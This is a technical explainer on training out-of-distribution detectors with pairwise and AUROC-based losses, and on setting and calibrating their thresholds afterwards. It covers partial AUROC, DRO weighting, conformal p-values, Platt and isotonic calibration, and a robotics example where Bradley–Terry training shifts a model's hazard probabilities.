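If c is 0.4, for instance, the right-hand side peaks at α = 0.4, where it equals 0.16. A variance can be rewritten in a similar way, as the lowest possible mean squared distance from a single number. Training then adjusts a, b and α along with the network, and the objective becomes

mean over ID examples of [(s(x) − a)² − 2αs(x)] + mean over outliers of [(s(y) − b)² + 2αs(y)] + 2α − α²

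Each step updates the network, a, and b to lower this quantity, and updates α to raise it. This min-max form has the same solution as the pairwise squared loss, but no term contains more than one example.

This loss is close to an absolute confidence objective, as its gradients show. When a, b and α have their best values, the gradient on an ID score is 2(s(x) − (b + 1)), and the gradient on an outlier's score is 2(s(y) − (a − 1)). The loss therefore pulls every ID example towards a level 1 above the mean outlier score, and every outlier towards a level 1 below the mean ID score. For the five scores used throughout (0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for ID inputs, 0.7 and 0.3 for OOD inputs), these levels are 1.5 and −0.23. They move with the scores, unlike the two fixed levels in Liu's energy loss.

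### The AUC margin loss

According to Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization*, these levels make the squared loss work poorly on easy examples and noisy labels. An ID example with a score of 3 is clearly in the right place, but the loss pulls its score down towards 1.5. When an ID image is mislabelled as an outlier, the loss pulls its score towards the outliers' level, and pulls harder the higher the score is.

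Their AUC margin loss is the squared-hinge version mentioned earlier. In the min-max form, a tunable margin m replaces the 1, and α must now be nonnegative. While the means are less than m apart, the levels are b + m for ID examples and a − m for outliers. Once the means are at least m apart, α is zero and the loss pulls each example only towards the mean of its own group. An existing program for the squared loss can be adapted by changing one line.

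Neither problem disappears completely. Training still pulls a very high ID score down to the ID mean. For a mislabelled ID image with an average ID score, the pull is proportional to m or to the current gap between the means, whichever is larger, so lowering m reduces the pull only until m equals that gap.

Yuan and colleagues compared the losses on two-class tasks, none of which was OOD detection. The first row below averages four ordinary image datasets, each with two network designs. All figures are AUROC.

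| Task | Positives in training | Cross-entropy | Squared loss | AUC margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 1% | 65.9% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| Tumour tissue | 1% | 83.9% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Melanoma | 7% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Mammograms | 13% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.4% |

The margin loss helps most when positive examples are rarest. An ensemble trained with it took first place in CheXpert, a chest X-ray competition, in August 2020. Its mean AUROC was 93.05%, compared with 92.99% for a rival that used cross-entropy, so the win is only weak evidence that the margin loss is better.

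The benchmark by Zhu and colleagues compares four composite losses, including the AUC margin loss, with six pairwise losses. The best composite loss beat the best pairwise loss on eight of the eleven tasks other than chest X-rays, but never by more than 0.9 points. Composite losses also took less time per step because they form no pairs.

On some tasks, whether the loss contained a square mattered much more. For lung consolidation, where 12% of the X-ray labels are uncertain and 66% are missing, the four losses with a squared or squared-hinge term had AUROCs of 83.6% to 84.8%, while the other six had 87.7% to 88.8%. The AUC margin loss tied for the lowest AUROC, although its tunable margin is meant to protect it from noisy labels. But the test set had only 202 images, and the squared losses scored slightly higher on another condition, edema. All ten losses are designed to optimize AUROC,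 so the benchmark does not compare ranking with ordinary classification.

### Equal AUROC, different errors

All the methods so far target the average over every pair, which can be the wrong objective. Suppose a test set has 20 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs, which make 200 pairs.

- Detector A ranks one ID input below all ten OOD inputs and gets everything else right.
- Detector B ranks two ID inputs below the same five OOD inputs and gets everything else right.

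Each detector has ten pairs in the wrong order and an AUROC of 0.95. To accept 95% of the ID inputs, a threshold has to accept 19 of the 20. For detector A, the threshold can reject the one misranked ID input and accept no OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 0%. For detector B, the threshold has to accept one of the two misranked ID inputs, along with the five OOD inputs that score above it, so the FPR95 is 50%.

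Partial AUROC counts only the pairs that matter for part of the ROC curve. One-way partial AUROC compares the ID inputs only with the highest-scoring OOD inputs, to focus on thresholds that accept few OOD inputs. The two-way version also requires thresholds to accept most ID inputs, so it keeps only the lowest-scoring ID inputs as well.

| Pairs counted | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
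| All ID inputs, top five OOD inputs | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Lowest two ID inputs, top five OOD inputs | 0.50 | 0 |

Training on partial AUROC involves sorting the scores in each batch, keeping the relevant examples and applying an ordinary pairwise loss to them. The selection changes as the network changes. It is also noisy, since the top 5% of 64 outliers is only about three images, and the hardest three in one batch may be easy compared with the whole collection.

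### From selection to weighting

A smoother alternative keeps all the outliers but gives the hard ones more weight. Take one ID example and let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be its losses against n outliers. Now choose weights wⱼ that add up to 1 and make the following as large as possible:

Σⱼ wⱼℓⱼ − τ Σⱼ wⱼ log(n wⱼ)

The first part favours outliers with large losses, and the second part penalises unequal weights. The positive number τ, a weighting temperature, sets the balance between them. The best weights are proportional to exp(ℓⱼ/τ), and the largest value is

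τ log( (1/n) Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ) )

Minimising this value trains the network against the worst reweighting of its outliers, which is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Zhu, Li and colleagues connected DRO with partial AUROC in *When AUC Meets DRO* (2022). If a cap of 1/(βn) on each weight replaces the penalty, the worst reweighting spreads the weight equally over the fraction β of outliers with the highest loss. The result is exactly the one-way partial AUROC loss, so the formula above is a softened version of that loss.

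For an ID example at 0.6 and outliers at 0.7 and 0.3, the squared hinge losses with a margin of 1 are 1.21 and 0.49. The harder outlier gets 67% of the weight at τ = 1 and 99.9% at τ = 0.1. When τ is very large, all outliers get equal weight and the loss becomes the ordinary average. With ℓ(d) = −d, the formula is almost the same as the one-against-many loss described earlier, which explains why a low temperature in that loss moves training towards partial AUROC.

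### tapAUC for critical applications

*Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications* (Bougaham and Frénay, 2025) considers factories and hospitals, where a missed anomaly is much worse than a false alarm. Its method, tapAUC, first trains on all pairs with a squared hinge loss. After this warm-up, it keeps every anomaly but only the lowest-scoring normal records in each batch, anywhere from half of them to a single one. The final threshold is just strict enough to catch every anomaly in the training data.

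They tested it on six small datasets, including card fraud, breast cancer and images of factory products that another model had first turned into tables of features. The averages on held-out data were:

| Training loss | Anomalies caught | Normal records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| tapAUC | 92.5% | 20.4% |
| Squared hinge on all pairs | 91.5% | 24.5% |
| One-way partial AUROC, weighted | 88.2% | 8.3% |
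| Two-way partial AUROC, weighted | 87.1% | 6.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 86.5% | 25.9% |

Compared with the weighted versions, tapAUC caught about four or five more of every hundred anomalies but raised more than twice as many false alarms. These are different operating points, so the table can't show which method learned the better order. The comparison with all pairs is closer, but most of the reduction in false alarms comes from the fraud data, and tapAUC raised more false alarms than the plain squared hinge on three of the six datasets. Bougaham and Frénay also chose the settings on the same held-out data they used for the results. They chose from 225 combinations for tapAUC and 10 for the squared hinge, which favours tapAUC.

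The choice of pairs does not quite fit the goal either. If a detector must catch every anomaly, the number of false alarms depends on the most normal-looking anomaly, because the threshold must be set to catch it. A restriction that fit this goal would keep only the hardest anomalies and compare them with all normal records. Restricting the normal records does no harm as long as the selection includes every normal record that an anomaly outscores. If it leaves any of these out, training ignores some of the false alarms it is supposed to reduce.

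### Average precision for rare anomalies

A bank's experts can check only the top of a list of millions of card payments, so the order further down hardly matters. For example, two detectors might each sort 1,000 legitimate payments and two fraudulent ones, with the most suspicious first. The first detector puts the frauds in places 1 and 101, and the second puts them in places 50 and 52. Both lists have 99 pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 0.95. An expert who checks the first twenty payments finds one fraud in the first list and none in the second. Average precision, with fraud as the positive class, is 0.51 for the first list and 0.03 for the second.

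Fréry, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Top Rank Optimization with Gradient Boosting for Supervised Anomaly Detection*, therefore train on a smooth version of average precision. For each anomaly y, they estimate what share of the records ranked at least as suspicious are in fact normal:

Σₓ σ((s(y) − s(x))/T) / Σ_z σ((s(y) − s(z))/T)

Here x runs over the normal records and z over all records. At a low temperature T, each sigmoid is close to 1 if the record looks more suspicious than y and close to 0 if it looks less suspicious. The average of this ratio over the anomalies approximates one minus the average precision. Moving an anomaly from second place to first changes the ratio a lot, while moving it from place 101 to place 100 barely changes it. AUROC increases by the same amount for both moves if the anomaly overtakes a normal record each time.

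The sigmoid version compares every anomaly with every record. Replacing the sigmoids with exponentials makes the anomaly's own score cancel out, which leaves

Σₓ exp(−s(x)) / Σ_z exp(−s(z))

This takes only one pass over the data, but Fréry and colleagues warn that its gradients can explode. They use gradient boosting partly to keep the gradients under control. It builds the score from many small models added one at a time. In their comparison, training on average precision did better at the top of the list than logistic boosting, RankBoost and another ranking method, and its advantage grew as anomalies became rarer.

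Average precision depends on how common anomalies are, so this objective makes most sense when the training data contain a realistic proportion of anomalies, as a bank's own records do. The size of an auxiliary outlier set is arbitrary, and doubling it would change which ranks count as the top of the list in the loss.

### ID examples among the outliers

Concentrating on hard pairs is risky when some of the outliers are actually in-distribution. If the in-distribution classes are dogs and cats, a large collection of web images will probably contain some of them, and pairing those images with labelled dogs and cats trains the network to rank one above the other when neither should rank higher.

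Over all pairs, this does surprisingly little damage. A hidden ID example outscores a random ID example half the time, whatever the detector. If a share ρ of the outliers is really ID, the measured AUROC is therefore

(1 − ρ) · AUROC + ρ/2

With ρ = 10%, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.905, but a better detector still scores higher than a worse one. A sigmoid ranking loss behaves the same way because it is symmetric.

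Selecting the hardest outliers removes this protection. Suppose that 1,000 outliers include 10 hidden ID images, and that the detector already scores the other 990 lower. The hidden images make up 1% of all outliers, 10% of the hardest 100 and all of the hardest 10, so training on the hardest 1% means training only on mistakes. The network can lower that loss by memorising the ten images or by lowering the scores of ID images that resemble them, and neither improves detection. Soft weights have the same problem. In the earlier example with one outlier at 0.7 and 99 at 0.3, the highest outlier received 97% of the gradient at T = 0.05. If that outlier were a mislabelled dog, nearly all of the outliers' gradient would come from one error.

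Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *ATOM*. ATOM is a pointwise method, but like pairwise methods it has to choose its outliers. It adds an outlier class to the classifier and trains on outliers, including some altered to fool the classifier. Before each epoch, it scores 400,000 random pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, sorts them from hardest to easiest, skips a chosen share of the hardest and trains on the next 100,000. The table gives average FPR95 on six OOD datasets.

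| Hardest outliers skipped | SVHN as ID data | CIFAR-10 as ID data | CIFAR-100 as ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| 12.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| 75% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 38.6% |

The CIFAR images come from the same collection as these outliers, so the collection contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images. Skipping the hardest eighth of the outliers cut the error on CIFAR-100 by 17 points. Even with the near-duplicates included, training on the hardest outliers beat random selection, which gave an FPR95 of 51.5% on CIFAR-100. The hardest outliers worked best for SVHN, whose house-number images do not overlap with the collection.

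The right share to skip is hard to know in advance. Chen, Li and colleagues chose it using separate validation outliers. This led them to skip half for CIFAR-100, which was five points worse than the best setting. Switching to a cleaner outlier collection, a small-image version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, helped more. Skipping none was then best on all three datasets, and FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell to 15.5%.

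When people know that a label covers a mixed group, they can instead train on its most anomalous-looking members, as Sultani's video detector does.

### Pairs that also need the right class

Most detectors work alongside a classifier, and a correctly ordered pair is of little use if the classifier then gives the ID input the wrong label. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *OpenAUC*, propose a measure that counts a pair only if both parts succeed:

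OpenAUC = P(s(X) > s(Y) and the classifier labels X correctly)

where X is a random ID example and Y a random OOD one. With the five scores, five of the six pairs are in the right order. If the classifier mislabels the ID input at 0.6, it loses the one correct pair that this input belongs to, and OpenAUC is 4/6. If it mislabels the input at 0.9, it loses two, and OpenAUC is 3/6. Accuracy and AUROC are the same in both cases, so no formula that combines only those two numbers could tell them apart. OpenAUC is higher in the first case because a threshold can reject the mislabelled input without rejecting the others.

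The training loss adds a pairwise squared loss to the usual cross-entropy, but leaves out every pair whose ID example the classifier currently gets wrong. The method makes synthetic outliers by mixing the internal features of two images from different known classes, and uses no real outliers.

On six image datasets with some classes held out as unknown, a strong version of cross-entropy training averaged 89.8% OpenAUC. Adding the pairwise loss without the correctness condition raised this to only 90.1%, and adding the condition raised it to 91.4%. Ranking against artificial outliers therefore helped little by itself, and most of the gain came from choosing which pairs to rank. Weighting the pairwise loss too heavily worsened the results, perhaps because some mixed features resemble a known class. Because OpenAUC averages over all thresholds, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial version for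 uses such as self-driving cars, which need to detect nearly all unknown objects.

*OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to models such as CLIP, which can classify images from new classes when given the class names. A pair now counts only if the known example scores higher than the new one and the model labels both correctly. If these three conditions were independent and had probabilities of 90%, 80% and 75%, OpenworldAUC would be 54%.

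Their training method learns short pieces of text, called prompts, that steer CLIP. One prompt classifies the known classes, others detect new ones, and a fixed handwritten prompt classifies the new classes. Since no new classes are available in training, the method repeatedly splits the known classes into two groups and treats one as new. It then ranks the "known" group above the "new" one with a squared loss. It keeps misclassified examples and gives each pair a weight that rises with the model's scores for the correct labels. In an ablation, this smooth weighting did better than a yes-or-no condition, which did slightly better than no condition.

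Over eleven datasets, the new method averaged 60.9%, compared with 47.8% for CLIP without training and 59.0% for the best of nine other trained methods. It came first on eight of the eleven. The most similar competitor, DeCoOp, which also uses separate detectors and artificial splits of the known classes, averaged 58.8%. On a dataset of aircraft models, the new method scored 11.4%, and the best method scored only 12.7%.

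## Choosing a threshold after training on order

Training a detector with a pairwise loss doesn't require a threshold, but using the detector does, because inputs then arrive one at a time, with no partner to compare them with. The only test is whether an input's score reaches the threshold, which *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) calls τ.

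Training on pairs does not determine the threshold τ. Adding a constant to every score does not change the loss, which is also true of the search-engine ranking losses in *RD-Suite* (2023), so one training run might put typical ID inputs around 3 and another around 103. Zero has no special meaning on either scale, so the threshold has to be set from data after training.

### A percentile of held-out scores

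The usual remedy is to score held-out ID examples and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of their scores. Training raises the scores of the ID examples in the training set, so a threshold based on those would be too high and would reject too many new ID inputs.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 held-out ID inputs and the 50th-lowest score is 2.11. With the threshold at 2.11, the detector rejects the 49 inputs that score lower and should reject about 5% of future ID inputs. If another training run had put every score 100 higher, the same procedure would give a threshold of 102.11 and the same decisions.

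The calculation uses no OOD inputs, so it can't control how many of them the detector misses. With the same threshold of 2.11, the detector misses none if all the OOD inputs score below it, but misses every input of a new kind that scores around 4.

Even the 5% holds only while the ID data stay the same. If a hospital buys a new scanner that lowers every score by 0.5, the detector will reject many more ordinary images. The 5% is also an average over all ID inputs, so the detector can reject some classes much more often than others. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a detector for tissue images whose known classes include healthy tissue and several familiar abnormalities. A single threshold that accepted 99% of all known samples rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the familiar abnormalities.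 The detector therefore uses a separate percentile threshold for each predicted class.

### Conformal p-values

How close to 5% the true rate comes depends on the number of held-out scores. Conformal p-values make this precise. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define the p-value of an input x, given n held-out calibration examples X₁, …, Xₙ, as

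p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples with s(Xᵢ) ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

A small p(x) means that few ID examples score as low as x. The detector rejects x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the acceptable rate of false rejections.

The guarantee holds because, if x is ID and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks when pooled with the calibration scores. The chance that p(x) is at most α is therefore at most α, for any scoring function and any calibration sample size. With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the rule rejects inputs that score below the 50th lowest calibration score, as in the example above.

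The conformal correction matters more in small samples. With 30 calibration scores, a common definition of the 5th percentile picks the second-lowest score, and 2/31 of new ID inputs, or 6.5%, fall below it on average. The conformal rule uses the lowest score and rejects an average of 1/31, or 3.2%. With fewer than 19 scores, it can't reject anything at the 5% level. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, uses the plain percentile with a few tens of demonstrations and describes the nominal rate as only indicative.

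This guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, but a user has only one. Across sets of 1,000 scores, the true false rejection rate follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and lies between 3.9% and 6.2% 90% of the time. With 100 scores, the range is 2.0% to 8.9%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) tested this kind of prediction on 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images, and the observed rates closely matched the theory.

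A cautious user can lower the threshold from the 50th lowest of 1,000 scores to the 41st, which gives at least a 90% chance that the true rate is no more than 5%. Bates and colleagues also provide a stronger adjustment that covers every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

When OOD inputs are rare, most rejections can be false alarms even if only 5% of ID inputs are rejected. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of ID inputs among the rejections to a chosen level α. It sorts the p-values of all m inputs, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. The p-values depend on each other because they share one calibration set, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*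 (2024) identifies this dependence as the main difficulty in the proof.

The procedure needs plenty of calibration data. With 1,000 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, so with 10,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, the procedure rejects either at least 100 inputs or none. Its guarantee again covers only the average share of false rejections, whereas *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share.

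The same idea works for whole batches of data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, computes one number for each incoming batch and raises an alarm if that number falls below a low quantile of the numbers from ID batches.

### One threshold for several kinds of OOD data

Suppose ID inputs score between 10 and 12, one kind of OOD input scores between 0 and 2, and another scores between 8 and 9. The AUROC is 1 against each kind. Someone who has seen only the first kind might set the threshold at 6, halfway between 2 and 10. That threshold would reject all of the first kind but accept all of the second.

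Setting the threshold from ID scores avoids that mistake, but the same threshold can still work for one kind of OOD data and fail for another. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors trained on CIFAR-10: ODIN, and SNGP, a network designed to become less certain far from its training data. They tried two thresholds for each detector, one that accepted 95% of the ID images and one that made the two error rates equal with CIFAR-100 as the validation OOD data. The last three columns give the share of OOD images that each detector accepted, with the AUROC for comparison.

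| Detector and threshold | ID rejected | TinyImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, AUROC | | 99.1% | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| ODIN, 95% of ID accepted | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, set on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, AUROC | | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| SNGP, 95% of ID accepted | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, set on CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

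ODIN has an AUROC of 90% on SVHN, but at the usual threshold it accepts half of the house numbers in that dataset. At the same threshold, it rejects almost 89% of the scenes in LSUN. A stricter threshold rejects most of the house numbers, but also a fifth of the in-distribution images.

A benchmark can hide this problem by choosing a new threshold for every OOD set, which a deployed system can't do. *OOD-RL-Bench*, for instance, sets the threshold for each type of anomaly to catch 95% of its examples. Its documentation warns that the best detector can depend on whether users measure AUROC, false alarms at this threshold or the delay before detection, so they have to decide which measure matters most. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend tuning one threshold on ID data or separate validation outliers and keeping it for every test set.

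The disagreement is often smaller when choosing between detectors rather than thresholds. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 scores in 48 settings. In 83% of the settings, the score that ranked first on a measure averaged over all thresholds was also in the top group on FPR95. This is partly because FPR95 separates the scores less sharply, so more of them tie at the top.

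### Turning an order into a probability

A percentile is enough if the only aim is to limit false rejections, but anyone who has to weigh the harms of the two errors, or combine the detector's output with other evidence, needs a probability. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of doctors, who prefer to treat a model's prediction as one piece of evidence among several. If wrongly accepting an OOD input is nine times as harmful as wrongly rejecting an ID one, the policy with the least expected harm is to accept an input only when the probability that it is ID is at least 90%.

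Pairwise training doesn't supply this probability. *Explain then Rank* (2024), a paper on search results, attributes the problem to the same cause, which is that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the pairwise loss. Two common methods use a labelled sample of ID and OOD inputs to fit the missing scale after training.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve:

P(x is ID) = σ(a · s(x) + b)

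Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, σ(a · s + b), to the detector's scores s on a labelled sample, choosing a and b to make the labels as probable as possible. This curve has exactly the right shape for a detector that has learned the ideal score of the pairwise logistic loss, T · log(p(x)/q(x)) + c. The best a is 1/T, and b cancels the arbitrary constant c. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) reports that an earlier ad ranker was trained with a pairwise squared hinge loss and then calibrated with Platt scaling.

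Isotonic regression finds the nondecreasing function of the score that best fits the labels, without assuming a particular curve. It does this by averaging the labels of neighbouring inputs that are in the wrong order. In the five-score example, the sorted scores are 0.3 (OOD), 0.6 (ID), 0.7 (OOD), 0.8 (ID) and 0.9 (ID). The inputs at 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so both get a probability of 1/2 of being ID. The input at 0.3 gets 0, and those at 0.8 and 0.9 get 1.

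Menon and colleagues propose training with a ranking loss and then applying isotonic regression. They prove that if the order is the best possible one, correct calibration recovers the true probabilities. The example also shows the weakness they warn about, because every future input that scores above 0.8 gets a probability of 1 on the evidence of two inputs. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it is less prone to such extremes in a small sample, but it is wrong if the true curve has a different shape.

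Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, show how much a good order is worth. Good probabilities give a good order directly, as Agarwal's earlier result showed. In the other direction, a good ranking can become a probability estimate or a classifier only with the help of the distribution or a labelled sample from it. With the best threshold, the classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

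√(2π(1 − π) · r)

where π is the share of ID inputs and r is how far the AUROC falls short of its maximum. If π is one half and r is 0.01, the excess error is at most 7 percentage points. A threshold chosen from a sample adds a further term that shrinks as the sample grows.

They also tested this on spam detection and internet advertisements. They trained a ranker on a third of the data, discarded that third, and used part of the rest either to choose a threshold for the ranker or to train a new classifier. Choosing a threshold worked better when there was little new data. With more data, training a new classifier worked better, because changing the threshold can't correct mistakes in the ranker's order.

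Any such probability depends on the share of OOD inputs in the calibration sample. Suppose that half the sample is OOD and an input gets a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If only one input in a hundred is OOD in actual use, the odds become 99 to 1 and the probability is 99%. The policy with the 90% cut-off should reject this input in the first setting and accept it in the second, although its score is the same. In Platt scaling, adding log 99 to b makes this correction. It works only if someone knows the new share and the OOD inputs in use resemble those in the sample, so a new kind of OOD input requires fitting a new curve.

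Another approach is to add a calibration loss during training. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024) describes how a weight then balances ranking quality against the accuracy of the probabilities, and argues for using separate parts of the network for the two aims.

### When the reference data change

Many detectors also depend on a finite reference set of ID examples, from which they compute such things as the average features of each class. A different set would have given slightly different scores and changed some decisions. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this effect in September 2026. They redrew the reference set 200 times by sampling from it with replacement, and recorded the standard deviation of each input's score, which they call its verdict instability, V(x). If the scores vary roughly normally,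 the chance that a decision flips is about

Φ(−|s(x) − τ| / V(x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An input that scores 0.5 above the threshold has a 2% chance of flipping if V(x) is 0.25, and a 31% chance if it is 1.

For a detector based on the distance to the nearest class average, the instability is approximately the spread of that class in the direction of the input, divided by the square root of the number of reference examples in the class. In a set of skin images, the rarest class had 80 reference examples and the most common had 4,693, so if their spreads were equal, the instability would be almost eight times as large for the rarest class. The full formula explained 92% of the variation in instability on these images. When the average class size replaced each class's actual size, the formula explained 28%.

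Lee and Kang found that on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine of eleven common detection scores tended to mark inputs as more out-of-distribution when the decisions about those inputs were more stable. This is almost the opposite of how people often read a low score, as a sign that the decision is uncertain. The features of an ID class vary a lot in a few directions and little in most others. A far-OOD image usually lies in one of the directions with little variation, where drawing a new sample of the class barely changes the class average.

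This matters if a system sends uncertain cases to a person. When Lee and Kang set aside the inputs that looked most out-of-distribution by Mahalanobis distance, the remaining decisions were 4% less stable on CIFAR-100 and 13% less stable on the skin images than when they set inputs aside at random. Setting aside the inputs with the most uneven distances to their nearest neighbours made the remaining decisions 7% and 20% more stable, respectively.

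All eleven comparisons use the instability of one simple distance detector instead of measuring instability separately for each score. A stable decision can also be wrong. The network and the threshold stayed fixed, so the results leave out variation from retraining. That variation can be large with a pairwise loss because the level of the scores can drift, as Liu and colleagues saw with energy. Anyone who retrains such a detector should compute a new percentile instead of keeping the old threshold.

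### An inherited threshold after Bradley–Terry training

A robotics experiment from November 2026 shows the harm that keeping the old threshold can do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, started with a language model that assigned probabilities to twelve possible outcomes of a simulated robot push, nine of them hazards such as dropping the object. They knew the true probabilities because they had simulated 80 variations of every push. On new layouts, the model's hazard probabilities were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

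They trained it further on pairs of candidate outcomes. A judge chose the outcome in each pair that was closer to what had happened, and the Bradley–Terry loss raised that outcome's probability relative to the other's. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 variations produced.

A small example shows how truthful comparisons can do this. Suppose a pushed block ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. When "middle" is compared with "left", "left" wins if the block ends up on the left, and "middle" wins if the block ends up on the right, because "middle" is closer to the truth. By symmetry, "middle" wins half of its comparisons with "right" too, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three outcomes a probability of one third.

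The robot carried out a push only if the predicted probability of a hazard was at most 23%, a threshold chosen for the original model. Where there were two training runs, the table gives the results of both. Utility is the chance of success minus three times the chance of a hazard, in percentage points. A rejected push has a utility of zero.

| Model | Probability on outcomes that never occur | Pushes wrongly rejected | Utility, old threshold | Utility, new threshold |
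|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the comparisons | 0.8 | 1.7% | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 39.0, 43.1 | 12.8%, 13.2% | 10.3, 10.3 | 13.4, 13.1 |
| Loss that uses the judge's rule | 0.5, 0.6 | 1.7%, 1.5% | 13.4, 13.4 | 12.7, 13.3 |

Training raised the predicted hazard probabilities, so the old threshold rejected many safe pushes and lost utility. Raising the threshold to between 42% and 46% removed this loss, which means that the model still ranked the pushes well by risk. But choosing the new threshold required the true outcomes, which the comparisons were meant to replace. The loss also depended on which outcomes received the misplaced probability. When Shi and colleagues removed four physically impossible hazards from the possible outcomes, the average loss fell below one point.

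An OOD detector trained on ID–OOD pairs wouldn't make the same error about probabilities, because its pairs meet the condition under which Pukdee and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fits. The failure of the old threshold applies more directly to this detector, because it requires only that training change the level of the scores.
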